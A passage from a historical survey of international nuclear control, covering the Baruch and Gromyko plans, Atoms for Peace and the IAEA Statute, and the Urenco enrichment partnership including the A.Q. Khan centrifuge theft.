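Both governments would have left it to the Security Council to judge violations. Under the Soviet version, the Council could have punished most countries, but a permanent member could have vetoed any punishment of itself or an ally. This would have exempted the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that caused the most concern. Under the American version, the Council could have outvoted the Soviet Union, but it would have depended on its members' armed forces, mainly those of the United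 States, to enforce its decisions.

### Who would give up what, and when

Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was in "effective operation" and governments had agreed on punishments for violations. He wanted the treaty to define the stages before that point but proposed no dates. Vannevar Bush had explained the military reason for going slowly while the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was being written. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, whereas the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If Washington gave up its monopoly in one step, Moscow would be the stronger power. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

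Gromyko argued that every month of delay preserved the American monopoly. He told the Security Council in February 1947 that a complete control system would take time to devise, and that requiring one before banning atomic weapons would postpone the ban indefinitely. He thought work on controls could continue after governments had signed the ban.

Wallace's letter to Truman, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), gave the clearest American account of the Soviet difficulty. He wrote that Moscow's two cards were American uncertainty about how far its atomic research had advanced and about how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stock of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. It was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its "only two cards" at once, and would then decide whether to continue the game. Wallace urged Truman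 to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events".

Baruch set no timetable, so the order of his middle steps below follows from the conditions in his speech.

| Plan | Point reached | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | The treaty is in force and the survey has begun | Keeps its bombs and plants, can make more bombs, and shares some information | Reveals its ore and admits foreign surveyors |
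| Baruch | The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Hands over its plants but keeps its finished bombs | Gives up its own bomb programme |
| Baruch | The control system is fully effective | Disposes of its bombs but still has people who know how to make them | Has no bomb and has never made one |
| Gromyko | The ban has been in force for three months | Has destroyed its bombs but keeps its plants, fissile material and experts | Has no bombs to destroy, and nobody checks its programme |
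| Gromyko | Governments agree on controls, if they can | Accepts inspection | Accepts inspection |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have left the process after the survey at little cost.

Each government had in effect proposed that the other take the first large risk. If the Soviet plan had collapsed after three months, the United States would have lost a small arsenal, still under twenty bombs in 1947 by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, and could have built more bombs with the plants it still had. But it would not have known whether the Soviet Union had stopped work, while newspapers would have reported American compliance. An American delegate pointed out in 1947 that destroying the bombs mattered less than controlling the fissile material inside them.

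Baruch called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion" in October, after Truman had forced Wallace out of the cabinet. According to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had "created the impasse". Baruch had a fair point, because he wanted the stages written into the treaty, so Washington could not simply have invented new conditions later. But the plan that the Commission adopted in December had the Commission itself judge when each stage was complete, and only Poland reliably sided with Moscow there. A halt in American bomb production during the survey would have given the Soviet Union something in exchange for its information, but the United States never offered one.

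### Molotov's moves and the vote of December 1946

Gromyko told the Commission in July that Moscow could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked a scientific committee whether effective control was feasible. The committee set political questions aside and reported in October that it saw no technical reason effective control would be impossible. The Soviet member accepted this conclusion only as hypothetical, complaining that the committee had too little information. Most of the information it did have came from the United States.

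The Soviet position was also causing concern in Moscow. Papers from Stalin's personal files, introduced by David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how the position changed that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, the security chief, warning that the delegation was on the defensive because it seemed to oppose any form of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" was necessary.

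Molotov addressed the General Assembly the next day. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly and called for a ban on atomic weapons as the most urgent part of general disarmament. The Americans replied that he had said nothing about control. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that inspection of atomic energy be separate from inspection of ordinary arms reductions, which he regarded as temporary. On 14 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution on disarmament that included much of Molotov's wording.

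This was a real change, because the Soviet Union now accepted inspection in principle. But it had not accepted international ownership or said what inspectors could see.

Baruch meanwhile pressed for a decision, and on 5 December he submitted recommendations for the Commission's report to the Security Council, including the ban on the veto. According to the American text, as translated from Gromyko's telegram home (Wilson Center, 1946), a treaty outlawing the bomb could not by itself ensure peaceful use and had to be part of a wider system of control. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate, saying he needed more time to study the proposals.

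On 30 December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled the result to Canberra that evening, and Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* in the *New York Herald Tribune*, timed the vote at 3.27 in the afternoon. The Commission sent the report to the Security Council the next day. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council, and the chronology at the start of Wu's study misdates the report to December 1947.

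Unlike the original American plan, the report that the Commission adopted did not require international ownership of mines or of ore in the ground, but the Authority would still manage the plants that made fissile material.

Before the vote, Gromyko repeated that the veto had to apply to sanctions. He also said that the control and inspection bodies should make their everyday decisions by majority "in appropriate cases", a concession Molotov had already made in the General Assembly. Wu, following Bechhoefer's history, dates this offer to 1947 and criticizes Baruch for not exploring it. Baruch had left his post by then, but Kihss's account shows that he heard the offer in person before he left. He responded by moving that the Commission adopt the report.

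The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the Commission agreed on, then dropped the idea. Baruch resigned within days. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But a majority in the Commission could not bind the Soviet Union, which still had its veto in the Security Council.

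### The negotiations from 1947 to 1949

The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. The Soviet delegation proposed twelve amendments, and on 11 June it presented a fuller plan for control, according to a US government chronology held by ICAAD. Under this plan, governments would keep their mines and plants, which international inspectors would visit periodically.

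The majority found the Soviet proposals far too weak because inspectors would not live at the plants and the proposals barely covered undeclared ones. American officials said that the plan was mainly about "bookkeeping and reports". Their criticism was sound for its time, but the plan was closer than Baruch's to what the NPT later required of countries without nuclear weapons. NPT inspections shared the weakness on undeclared plants that the majority had identified in 1947, as the discovery of Iraq's secret program showed in 1991.

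The Commission's majority tried to make international ownership less alarming. Its second report, of September 1947, described the Authority as a trustee for all the signatories. The treaty would set rules for distributing plants and stockpiles, so that the Authority could not favour one country. Inspectors would need warrants or special consent for some searches. These provisions did not satisfy Gromyko, who had already called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's economy. Ten members approved the report, Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against.

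The Commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but it had no power to impose the plan.

That autumn Moscow, which had always demanded that the ban come first, proposed that one convention banning the weapons and another establishing controls take effect at the same time. It still refused international ownership. A November directive to its delegation, listed in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, also rejected quotas on atomic production unless there was a ban. The majority saw little improvement in a simultaneous start while the controls remained so limited. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and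 the talks continued until November, when the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work.

### Was agreement possible?

Some historians see the Baruch Plan as propaganda. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, calls it an "obvious propaganda ploy". The British physicist Patrick Blackett suggested early on that some Americans supported the plan because they expected it to fail. After Gromyko's speech in June 1946, the columnist David Lawrence reported "quite a sigh of relief" among people in Washington who had never wanted to share the secret.

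Other evidence suggests that the Americans were sincere, at least at the start. The consultants believed in their scheme, and Baruch's advisers appear to have come to support it as they studied it. Baruch's changes made Soviet agreement less likely, but they were also meant to help win the consent of the Senate, which any treaty needed. Before his confirmation, he had promised senators in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. American motives were probably mixed from the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They think Moscow was doing the same, while also trying to learn about the American programme.

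Wu puts more weight on American mistakes. She argues that officials worked out what would make control effective but gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept, and that they treated the technical findings as if they could settle a political conflict. Wu also mentions the argument that Washington might have won some concession on inspectors by recognizing Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence.

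A group of lawyers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had drafted a milder treaty, which the Endowment published three days after Baruch's speech. It left the veto unchanged and worked through national atomic commissions. If the international body suspected a violation, all members would suspend nuclear dealings with the country concerned while the body investigated. The draft would have removed the dispute over the veto but left the hardest questions open, since it still depended on international inspection and its stages were essentially those of the American plan.

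The Soviet papers give little reason to think that Moscow would have accepted even this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway concludes that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their proposals does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. He thinks they wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly and to offer an alternative that looked reasonable. In the cables he summarizes, they discuss wording and tactics but never the terms on which they would stop building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the bomb either.

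Gromyko's recollection came late, and most of the papers date from the last three months of 1946, when positions had already hardened, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a better offer in the spring. Still, the later negotiations support Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. The Soviet Union made some concessions on majority voting in 1946 and on timing in 1948, but it would not accept foreign managers or the kind of inspection the West considered essential, and the two sides reached no agreement. A more flexible American delegate could have avoided the quarrel over the veto and perhaps shown how little control Moscow was willing to accept. A treaty would also have required Truman to give up bombs before he was sure of Soviet compliance, or Stalin to open his country to inspectors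 and abandon a weapon he was three years from testing.

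## Atoms for Peace and the international pool of fissile material

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much more limited agreement than the one the United Nations had failed to reach in the 1940s. He told the General Assembly on 8 December that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, should give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allot it to peaceful work in medicine, farming and above all electricity generation.

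By then the American monopoly had ended. Eisenhower told the Assembly that the Soviet Union had exploded a series of atomic devices, at least one involving thermonuclear reactions, and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, written during the monopoly, still prohibited nuclear cooperation with foreign countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, as Scheinman recalls in his essay for the Arms Control Association. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act to permit cooperation.

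### The logic of 1946 reversed

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants, but Eisenhower's proposal left every plant with its owner. The nuclear powers could go on making bombs and decide for themselves how much material to give to the pool. Eisenhower saw a "great virtue" in being able to start without a worldwide system of inspection, which had aroused so much suspicion before. Because the first contributions would be small, a government that deposited a few kilograms would risk almost nothing, and it could stop if the others gave nothing. Under both the Baruch and Gromyko plans, one side had to take a large risk before it knew whether the other would comply.

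Eisenhower meant the pool to reduce armaments. One of the four aims he promised to put to Congress was to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the deposits would in time bring American and Soviet stocks below the level at which either country could launch a knock-out blow. David Fischer, who wrote it, helped to negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked for the agency until the early 1980s. His essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, *Looking back*, adds that a freeze on the production of new fissile material was supposed to follow.

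The freeze was essential to the scheme. A stockpile shrinks only if its owner deposits more material each year than its plants produce, and the speech set no limit on production. Equal deposits would also have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States. By Fischer's figures, the United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet Union 50. If each had deposited the material for 40 warheads, the United States would have given up about 3 per cent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union 80 per cent. Eisenhower left the ratio to private talks, so the two countries could have agreed on unequal shares, but the United States would then have had to give up much more material than the Soviet Union. Without a freeze, both arsenals grew, and by 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,700.

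American officials soon played down the proposal's link with disarmament. On 1 May 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Soviet government in a note that the proposal was "not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, quote the note alongside Eisenhower's words.

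### Soviet objections

The State Department handed the Soviet ambassador an outline of the agency in March 1954. Molotov, the foreign minister, rejected it in April for two reasons. The pool would leave existing weapons in place, and Moscow wanted governments to renounce them first. The plutonium made in peaceful reactors would also add to the material available for bombs.

Dulles doubted the second point. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation to the first strategic arms limitation talks, recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. According to Fischer, when the Soviets asked how the United States would stop bomb material from spreading, the Americans could only reply that "ways could be found".

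Molotov's technical objection was correct, and it exposed a gap in Eisenhower's proposal that the 1946 plan did not have. The consultants had reserved plutonium-producing reactors for the Authority, whereas Eisenhower's agency would help many countries acquire power reactors. But Molotov's remedy was weak, because he again called for a ban on atomic weapons without the inspection needed to enforce it.

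The United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union, which changed the agency's purpose, because a pool of only Western material could not draw down both arsenals. In November 1954 the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a "clearing house", which would match requests with suppliers and hold no material itself. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, asked whether such an agency could veto nuclear trade between countries. Lodge answered that states could still transfer fissile material to each other without the agency's consent. This reassured governments that feared interference, but it also meant the agency would have to compete with its own sponsors for this trade.

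Eight countries began drafting a statute in early 1955: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. On 18 July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and promised the agency 50 kg of fissile material. It now accepted that the agency should act as a bank as well as a clearing house. The United States, in turn, returned to the idea of a pool. The Soviet Union also gradually dropped its opposition to safeguards, a change that Bechhoefer and Stein call "on the surface at least" a complete about-face. In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the eight drafting countries, and by April the group had a revised text.

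### Indian objections and the 1956 conference

Eighty-two states met in New York in September 1956 to settle the Statute. They spent about half of their debates on safeguards, and India led the opposition with three objections to the draft.

- The agency should apply only the safeguards written into each agreement, so that it could accept weaker ones in some cases.
- Countries should have to account only for the fissile material that the agency supplied. This would have exempted natural uranium and any plutonium made from it.
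- The agency should not control the plutonium that a country recovered from used fuel.

India planned to burn natural uranium in a research reactor called CIRUS. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, which would not need to import it. He also argued that if safeguards followed each new generation of material, a country that once accepted help could never be free of inspection. He said the power over plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the agency's Board of Governors, dominate the countries it assisted.

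The Americans replied that plutonium then had few peaceful uses, so if each country kept what it recovered, many would accumulate stocks useful for little except bombs. France shared India's dislike of safeguards on natural uranium. Fischer connects this dislike with French resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb.

The Soviet delegate objected that inspection would apply to the recipients of aid, mostly poor countries, but not to the suppliers. He thought inspection would matter only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons that covered both groups. He was right that the treatment was unequal. The Baruch Plan would eventually have placed American plants under international control, but the new Statute did not require this of any nuclear power.

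India also suggested that a state with a weapons programme should receive no help from the agency, because fuel for its civilian reactors would free its own material for bombs. This argument applied to the pool as well, since a nuclear power that contributed material could replace it from its own plants, and the Statute would not prevent this.

The French and Swiss delegations worked out a compromise on plutonium, and the conference approved the Statute unanimously. Seventy states signed it on 26 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

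### The articles on supply and deposit

Article IX of the IAEA Statute sets out how the pool works. Members may offer the agency as much fissile material as they think advisable, on terms they agree with it. They tell the agency each year what they are prepared to provide. When the Board approves a project, the agency can instruct a member to deliver material from its offer to the country concerned. A member cannot reserve its material for a particular project. Under Article XIII the agency pays for what it receives unless the two sides agree otherwise, so a member's contribution could be a sale.

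A member may keep the material it offers until the agency calls for it, or store it in the agency's depots if the agency agrees. The agency can demand only what is "really necessary" for its own operations and research, so it has to leave most of the material with members unless they choose to send it. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the drafters added "really", which they thought bad English, because the Soviets insisted.

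The drafters required the agency to protect its stocks from bad weather, theft, sabotage and seizure by force, and to spread them around the world so that no country or region would have a large concentration. The consultants of 1946 had proposed distributing plants and stockpiles for a similar reason. Bechhoefer and Stein thought Vienna, the agency's planned headquarters, was a poor place for a depot. They suggested an island from which guards could dump the material into the sea in an emergency.

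Article XII deals with plutonium and other fissile material that a country recovers from used fuel. It applies to agency projects and to other activities that governments have asked the agency to safeguard. The country may keep what it needs for research or for reactors that it already has or is building, under continuing safeguards. The agency may require the country to deposit any excess with it, but must return the deposit promptly when the country has a permitted use for it. This right of return was the core of the compromise with India, since it prevented the Board from withholding plutonium for economic or political reasons.

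Eisenhower had wanted the strongest military powers to deposit fissile material, but the final text made their deposits voluntary, while countries that received help could be required to deposit theirs. The agency never applied the rule generally, and talks between 1978 and 1982 on storing plutonium under it also failed.

If inspectors found a violation, the Board could stop assistance, ask for the return of material and report the matter to the UN Security Council, where permanent members kept the vetoes that Baruch had tried to remove. The agency could not recover misused material unless the country holding it cooperated.

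### What governments offered and what the agency supplied

On the last day of the conference the United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235. It also promised to match whatever all other members provided before July 1960. Britain had already offered 20 kg and the Soviet Union 50 kg.

These figures count only the uranium-235, and the reactor fuel made with it would weigh much more. At 4.5 per cent enrichment, the American offer would make about 111 tonnes of fuel, the Soviet offer 1.1 tonnes and the British offer less than half a tonne. The matching promise would have added only 70 kg of uranium-235 if nobody else contributed.

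The American offer was also less of a sacrifice than it looked, because it came out of 20,000 kg that the United States had set aside in February 1956 for peaceful use by friendly countries. It therefore took nothing further from the material available for weapons. Fischer doubts that any inducement could have persuaded the Soviet Union to significantly cut its stock of fissile material, which was still scarce.

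The agency never became a working bank. It approved many projects, but few involved large plants or much nuclear material. Only two, in Mexico and Yugoslavia, provided a power reactor and its fuel. In both cases the government wanted to keep a political distance from the real supplier. The manufacturer shipped the reactor and fuel directly, and the agency's involvement was a formality. In 1968 the agency also arranged the supply of American enriched uranium for the booster rods of Pakistan's Kanupp power reactor. It had no fuel reserve comparable to Eisenhower's bank until it set up the LEU bank in Kazakhstan more than half a century later.

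### Why states preferred bilateral deals

The United States signed its first agreement under the new law with Turkey in May 1955, more than two years before the agency existed. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had them with 26. The two governments were competing for influence, and a reactor supplied through the agency would have earned them less credit. Senator John Pastore warned that "we shall have lost the battle" if the Soviets took the lead in bringing atomic power to Asia.

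Many members of Congress also preferred direct supply because it let them decide who received American material. They did not want the material to reach the Soviet Union or its allies through an agency in which Moscow had a say.

American agreements also often gave customers better terms than the agency did. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out in 1957 that the Statute provided for initial offers covering one year unless the Board decided otherwise, while American agreements generally promised fuel for at least five. A country could hardly plan a power station around a one-year supply. The United States also paid its partners for the plutonium in their used fuel, which the agency could not afford to do. The agency might have to charge for storage, handling and inspection as well as the fuel, and its Board had to examine the applicant's plans, finances and safety standards before approving a project.

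The Soviet Union placed even fewer controls on its customers. They promised to use the assistance peacefully and to return used fuel, but they did not have to accept inspectors. Returning the fuel was a real safeguard because it removed the plutonium from the country. But the Soviet terms gave governments that disliked inspection a reason to avoid the agency.

Bechhoefer and Stein foresaw that the agency might lose "practically all feasible projects" to others. They suggested that the great powers hand over their bilateral programmes to it, or at least reserve certain types or sizes of reactor for it, but the powers did neither. Demand for the agency's fuel was low in any case. Atomic power did not become competitive until the 1960s, although Eisenhower had said it was "no dream of the future". By 1957, Fischer writes, there was a glut of nuclear material, and the agency would have found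 few customers for a store of it.

### From bank to inspectorate

In its first years the agency had no safeguards system and nothing to inspect. American officials checked material supplied under American agreements, and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had its own inspectors. The agency turned to work that governments would let it do, such as training, technical advice and promoting the use of radioactive isotopes in farming and medicine.

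Under most of the American agreements, the agency was expected to take over the inspections eventually. Some recipients may have preferred this, since international inspectors would be less objectionable than the supplier's officials. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at the NORA research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the agency introduced two comprehensive safeguards systems between 1964 and 1971.

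In 1956, Thailand proposed an amendment allowing the agency to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates considered this naive because they could not imagine a government inviting inspectors to its own plants. The drafters did not bother to provide a way of recovering the cost. Fischer notes that the clause later became a legal basis for the inspections that the NPT requires.

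The agency could take on inspection much more easily than banking fissile material because inspection did not require the nuclear powers to give up any material. Inspection also served the interest that the United States and the Soviet Union had come to share in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, while the original pool would have limited the two powers themselves.

### Did Atoms for Peace slow proliferation or speed it?

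The American officials who ran the programme knew that it could spread the means to make weapons. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, concludes that promotion and control were in substance "contradictory; the success of the one tended to hurt the other". It also records doubts in 1956 about whether effective safeguards were possible. One task force estimated that a moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who directed the Commission's international work, asked whether the United States should withdraw from the policy and decided that it should not, because other suppliers would take its place and care less about diversion.

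The British writer Leonard Beaton wrote in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the owners of nuclear weapons had tried to spread the industry needed to make them. Atoms for Peace spread knowledge as well as equipment. In August 1955 about 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on peaceful atomic energy, where France published the technology for recovering plutonium from used fuel. After that, the only major nuclear technologies still secret were enrichment and bomb construction. Some exports could be used directly in weapons. The United States, for example, supplied South Africa's SAFARI research reactor with uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

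India's 1974 nuclear test is the critics' best evidence against Atoms for Peace. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied reactor that India had in mind when it opposed safeguards on natural uranium in 1956. The deal with Canada was bilateral, so the Statute's rules did not automatically apply. The test bore out Molotov's warning. It also showed that inspection came too late, because suppliers were exporting reactors years before the agency had inspectors.

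Fischer defends the policy by arguing that nuclear technology was going to spread anyway. The Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs without it, and France had its own ambitions. After the Suez crisis of 1956, the French government agreed to provide Israel with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology. An American refusal to export reactors would not have prevented this. In Fischer's view, the United States could only choose whether to attach controls to the spread, and no other country was interested in taking the lead. He also credits the programme with drawing Washington and Moscow into cooperation against proliferation in the 1960s. Fischer spent most of his career at the agency, so he had reason to value its work, but Atoms for Peace did create the agency whose inspectors the NPT later relied on.

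Most countries that received American or Soviet assistance never built a bomb, but many of them may never have wanted one, so this does not settle the dispute. Fischer holds that security needs mattered more than either American secrecy or later export controls. If he is right, the programme deserves less blame for proliferation than Beaton gave it, but safeguards also deserve less credit for restraint. The Indian case suggests that aid could still help a government that wanted a nuclear explosive get one sooner, particularly when the supplier relied on a promise of peaceful use. In 1978, four years after India's test, Congress tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports, which Fischer regards as the end of Atoms for Peace.

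## Urenco: a multinational enrichment company that lasted

Atoms for Peace gave many countries reactors, but nearly all of them depended on others for enriched fuel. Until 1970 enrichment was mainly a monopoly of the American and Soviet governments, according to *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a critical history by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each working on the gas centrifuge, which uses far less electricity than the gaseous diffusion plants then in use. On 4 March 1970, one day before the NPT came into force, they signed a treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands to develop it together. The resulting company, Urenco, still enriches uranium in all three countries and now also in the United States.

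### Why three governments pooled their work

The preamble to the Treaty of Almelo, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives mostly commercial reasons for the collaboration. The three governments expected nuclear power stations to multiply, wanted a European source of fuel for them, and thought joint industry would help integrate Europe's economies. They also agreed to merge their research to compete with other sources of enriched uranium, then chiefly the American plants.

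Non-proliferation comes last in the preamble, but it mattered a good deal to West Germany's neighbours. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but a purely German enrichment plant would still have caused alarm, above all in Moscow. West Germany built its first pilot plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. Its plant at Gronau, just across the border in West Germany, did not open until 1985.

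### A company and a committee

Under the treaty, a jointly owned company, in which each country may hold an equal share, builds and runs the plants and sells their services. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company and makes every decision unanimously. The committee can give the company binding directives on subjects the treaty assigns to the committee, but it has no part in daily operations, according to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*.

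| Decision | Who takes it | Can one government block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations and ordinary business | Urenco's board and managers | Not under the treaty |
| The site of a major new plant | The company proposes, the Joint Committee approves | Yes |
| Sending technology, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries | Joint Committee | Yes |
| Changes in who owns the company | Joint Committee | Yes |
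| Safeguards and secrecy rules | Joint Committee | Yes, even if the change would make them stricter |
| An agreement with a new partner country | The three governments together | Yes |

Requiring the three governments to agree unanimously makes it hard to export anything dangerous, but it also protects a careless partner. A government that thought another's security too lax could not outvote it. The concerned government could ask for arbitration, but any of the three could refuse on security grounds.

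Each government also gave up the right to enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges outside the partnership. A government may start a new commercial research programme alone only if it has first offered the work to the joint company and the company has not accepted within four months. In exchange, the company must do its best to fill every order from the three countries. It must also fill orders that require new capacity, provided the customer's country covers whatever finance the others will not. Members therefore don't need their own plants to be sure of fuel.

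These promises cover only centrifuges and only commercial use, and any member could withdraw on a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years. The company may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but the treaty does not mention naval fuel. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish press report based on the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, states that the original agreement let Britain use Urenco's product in its nuclear submarine reactors. None of the treaty's seventeen articles explicitly grants this right, though the ban on making bomb material does not rule it out.

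### The Khan theft

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan had clearance only for limited work, but within days FDO sent him to the Almelo plant, and he returned many times. Late in 1974 the Dutch partner wanted German documents on newer centrifuges translated. Khan, who knew German and Dutch, spent sixteen days translating them in a restricted part of the Almelo site.

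Khan had already offered his help to Pakistan. India's nuclear test in May 1974 had shaken Pakistan, and that September Khan wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, whose government had begun a weapons programme two years earlier. Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan, grew suspicious and warned his managers. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. Dutch officials were watching him by then but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could follow his contacts.

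Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 and never went back to his job. He had copies of centrifuge designs and the names of about a hundred companies that supplied parts and materials, although he always denied stealing anything. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the designs, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. Export rules in the 1970s covered complete centrifuges but few of their parts, so Pakistani buyers could often order the parts openly from firms in Western Europe.

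From 1976, Khan ran the project that built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The plant was making HEU by the early 1980s, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Pakistan might have built them without him, since it had already started work on enrichment and was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but he probably saved it years.

Beginning in 1987, Khan and a network of middlemen sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. Libya also bought a bomb design. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship stopped that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. The first centrifuges that Iran installed at Natanz, its main enrichment site, were derived from a machine he had copied in the Netherlands.

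Iraqi agents acquired Urenco's technology, as Pakistan had, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). Iraq's main sources, in the late 1980s, were engineers who had worked for a German centrifuge contractor.

A German television programme made the Khan affair public in March 1979. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to get secret information from former colleagues by letter. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. The treaty obliged the Dutch government to ensure that centrifuge information did not help any country acquire nuclear weapons, but it set no penalty for failure. The treaty's parties could have begun to withdraw in July 1981, while the scandal was still recent, but none did.

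Governments tightened the rules slowly. Between 1980 and 1983, the Urenco governments and other owners of centrifuge technology worked out how IAEA inspectors could enter centrifuge halls at short notice without learning how to build the machines. Exporting countries added centrifuge components to their control lists in 1984, and after the 1991 Gulf War they extended the lists to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. Hibbs and Rengifo write that the Urenco partners have shared one system for protecting data since at least the mid-1990s, backed by their police and counter-intelligence services. After Khan's confession, the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons technology to private groups.

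### Black boxes in the United States and France

By the 1990s Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States, its largest foreign market, but it could not send secret technology there without the three governments' consent. They signed the Treaty of Washington with the American government in July 1992. According to Urenco, the treaty applied the Almelo conditions to a plant in the United States. Production at Eunice, New Mexico, began in 2010.

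France bought into Urenco's centrifuge technology rather than into Urenco itself. Its state-controlled nuclear company Areva, now Orano, needed centrifuges to replace the ageing diffusion plant of the Eurodif consortium. Urenco put its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold Areva half of it in 2006. The Treaty of Cardiff, which France and the three Almelo governments signed in 2005, set the terms. The two owners still compete in enrichment, and the European Commission forbade them to use ETC to exchange commercial secrets. The Treaty of Paris of 2011 would have allowed Areva to install ETC machines at a plant in the United States, but Areva never built the plant.

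ETC designs and makes the centrifuges and keeps the technology secret. Urenco and Orano run the plants but may not study the machines' inner workings. In this black-box arrangement, the operator knows what goes in, what comes out and how to keep the plant safe. A committee of the four governments, on which shareholders have no seat, must ensure that ETC's owners learn nothing secret beyond what safe operation requires. The rule covers drawings, files and anything someone could learn from the equipment itself.

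ETC has had to share some secrets in what Hibbs and Rengifo describe as "gray" areas. American regulators could not license the Eunice plant without some assurance that it was safe, so a few of them, and a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary, received classified design information. The workers who assemble the centrifuges for a new plant also received some. Each group received only part of the information, under formal agreements.

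Nobody has yet tried the black-box arrangement in a host state with a strong motive to cheat. The United States and France had nuclear weapons and enrichment plants long before they received these centrifuges. The arrangement also protects only against copying, not seizure. A government that took over a plant would not need to know how to build centrifuges to run the ones it had, though it would struggle to replace them as they failed.

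### Plants and owners in 2026

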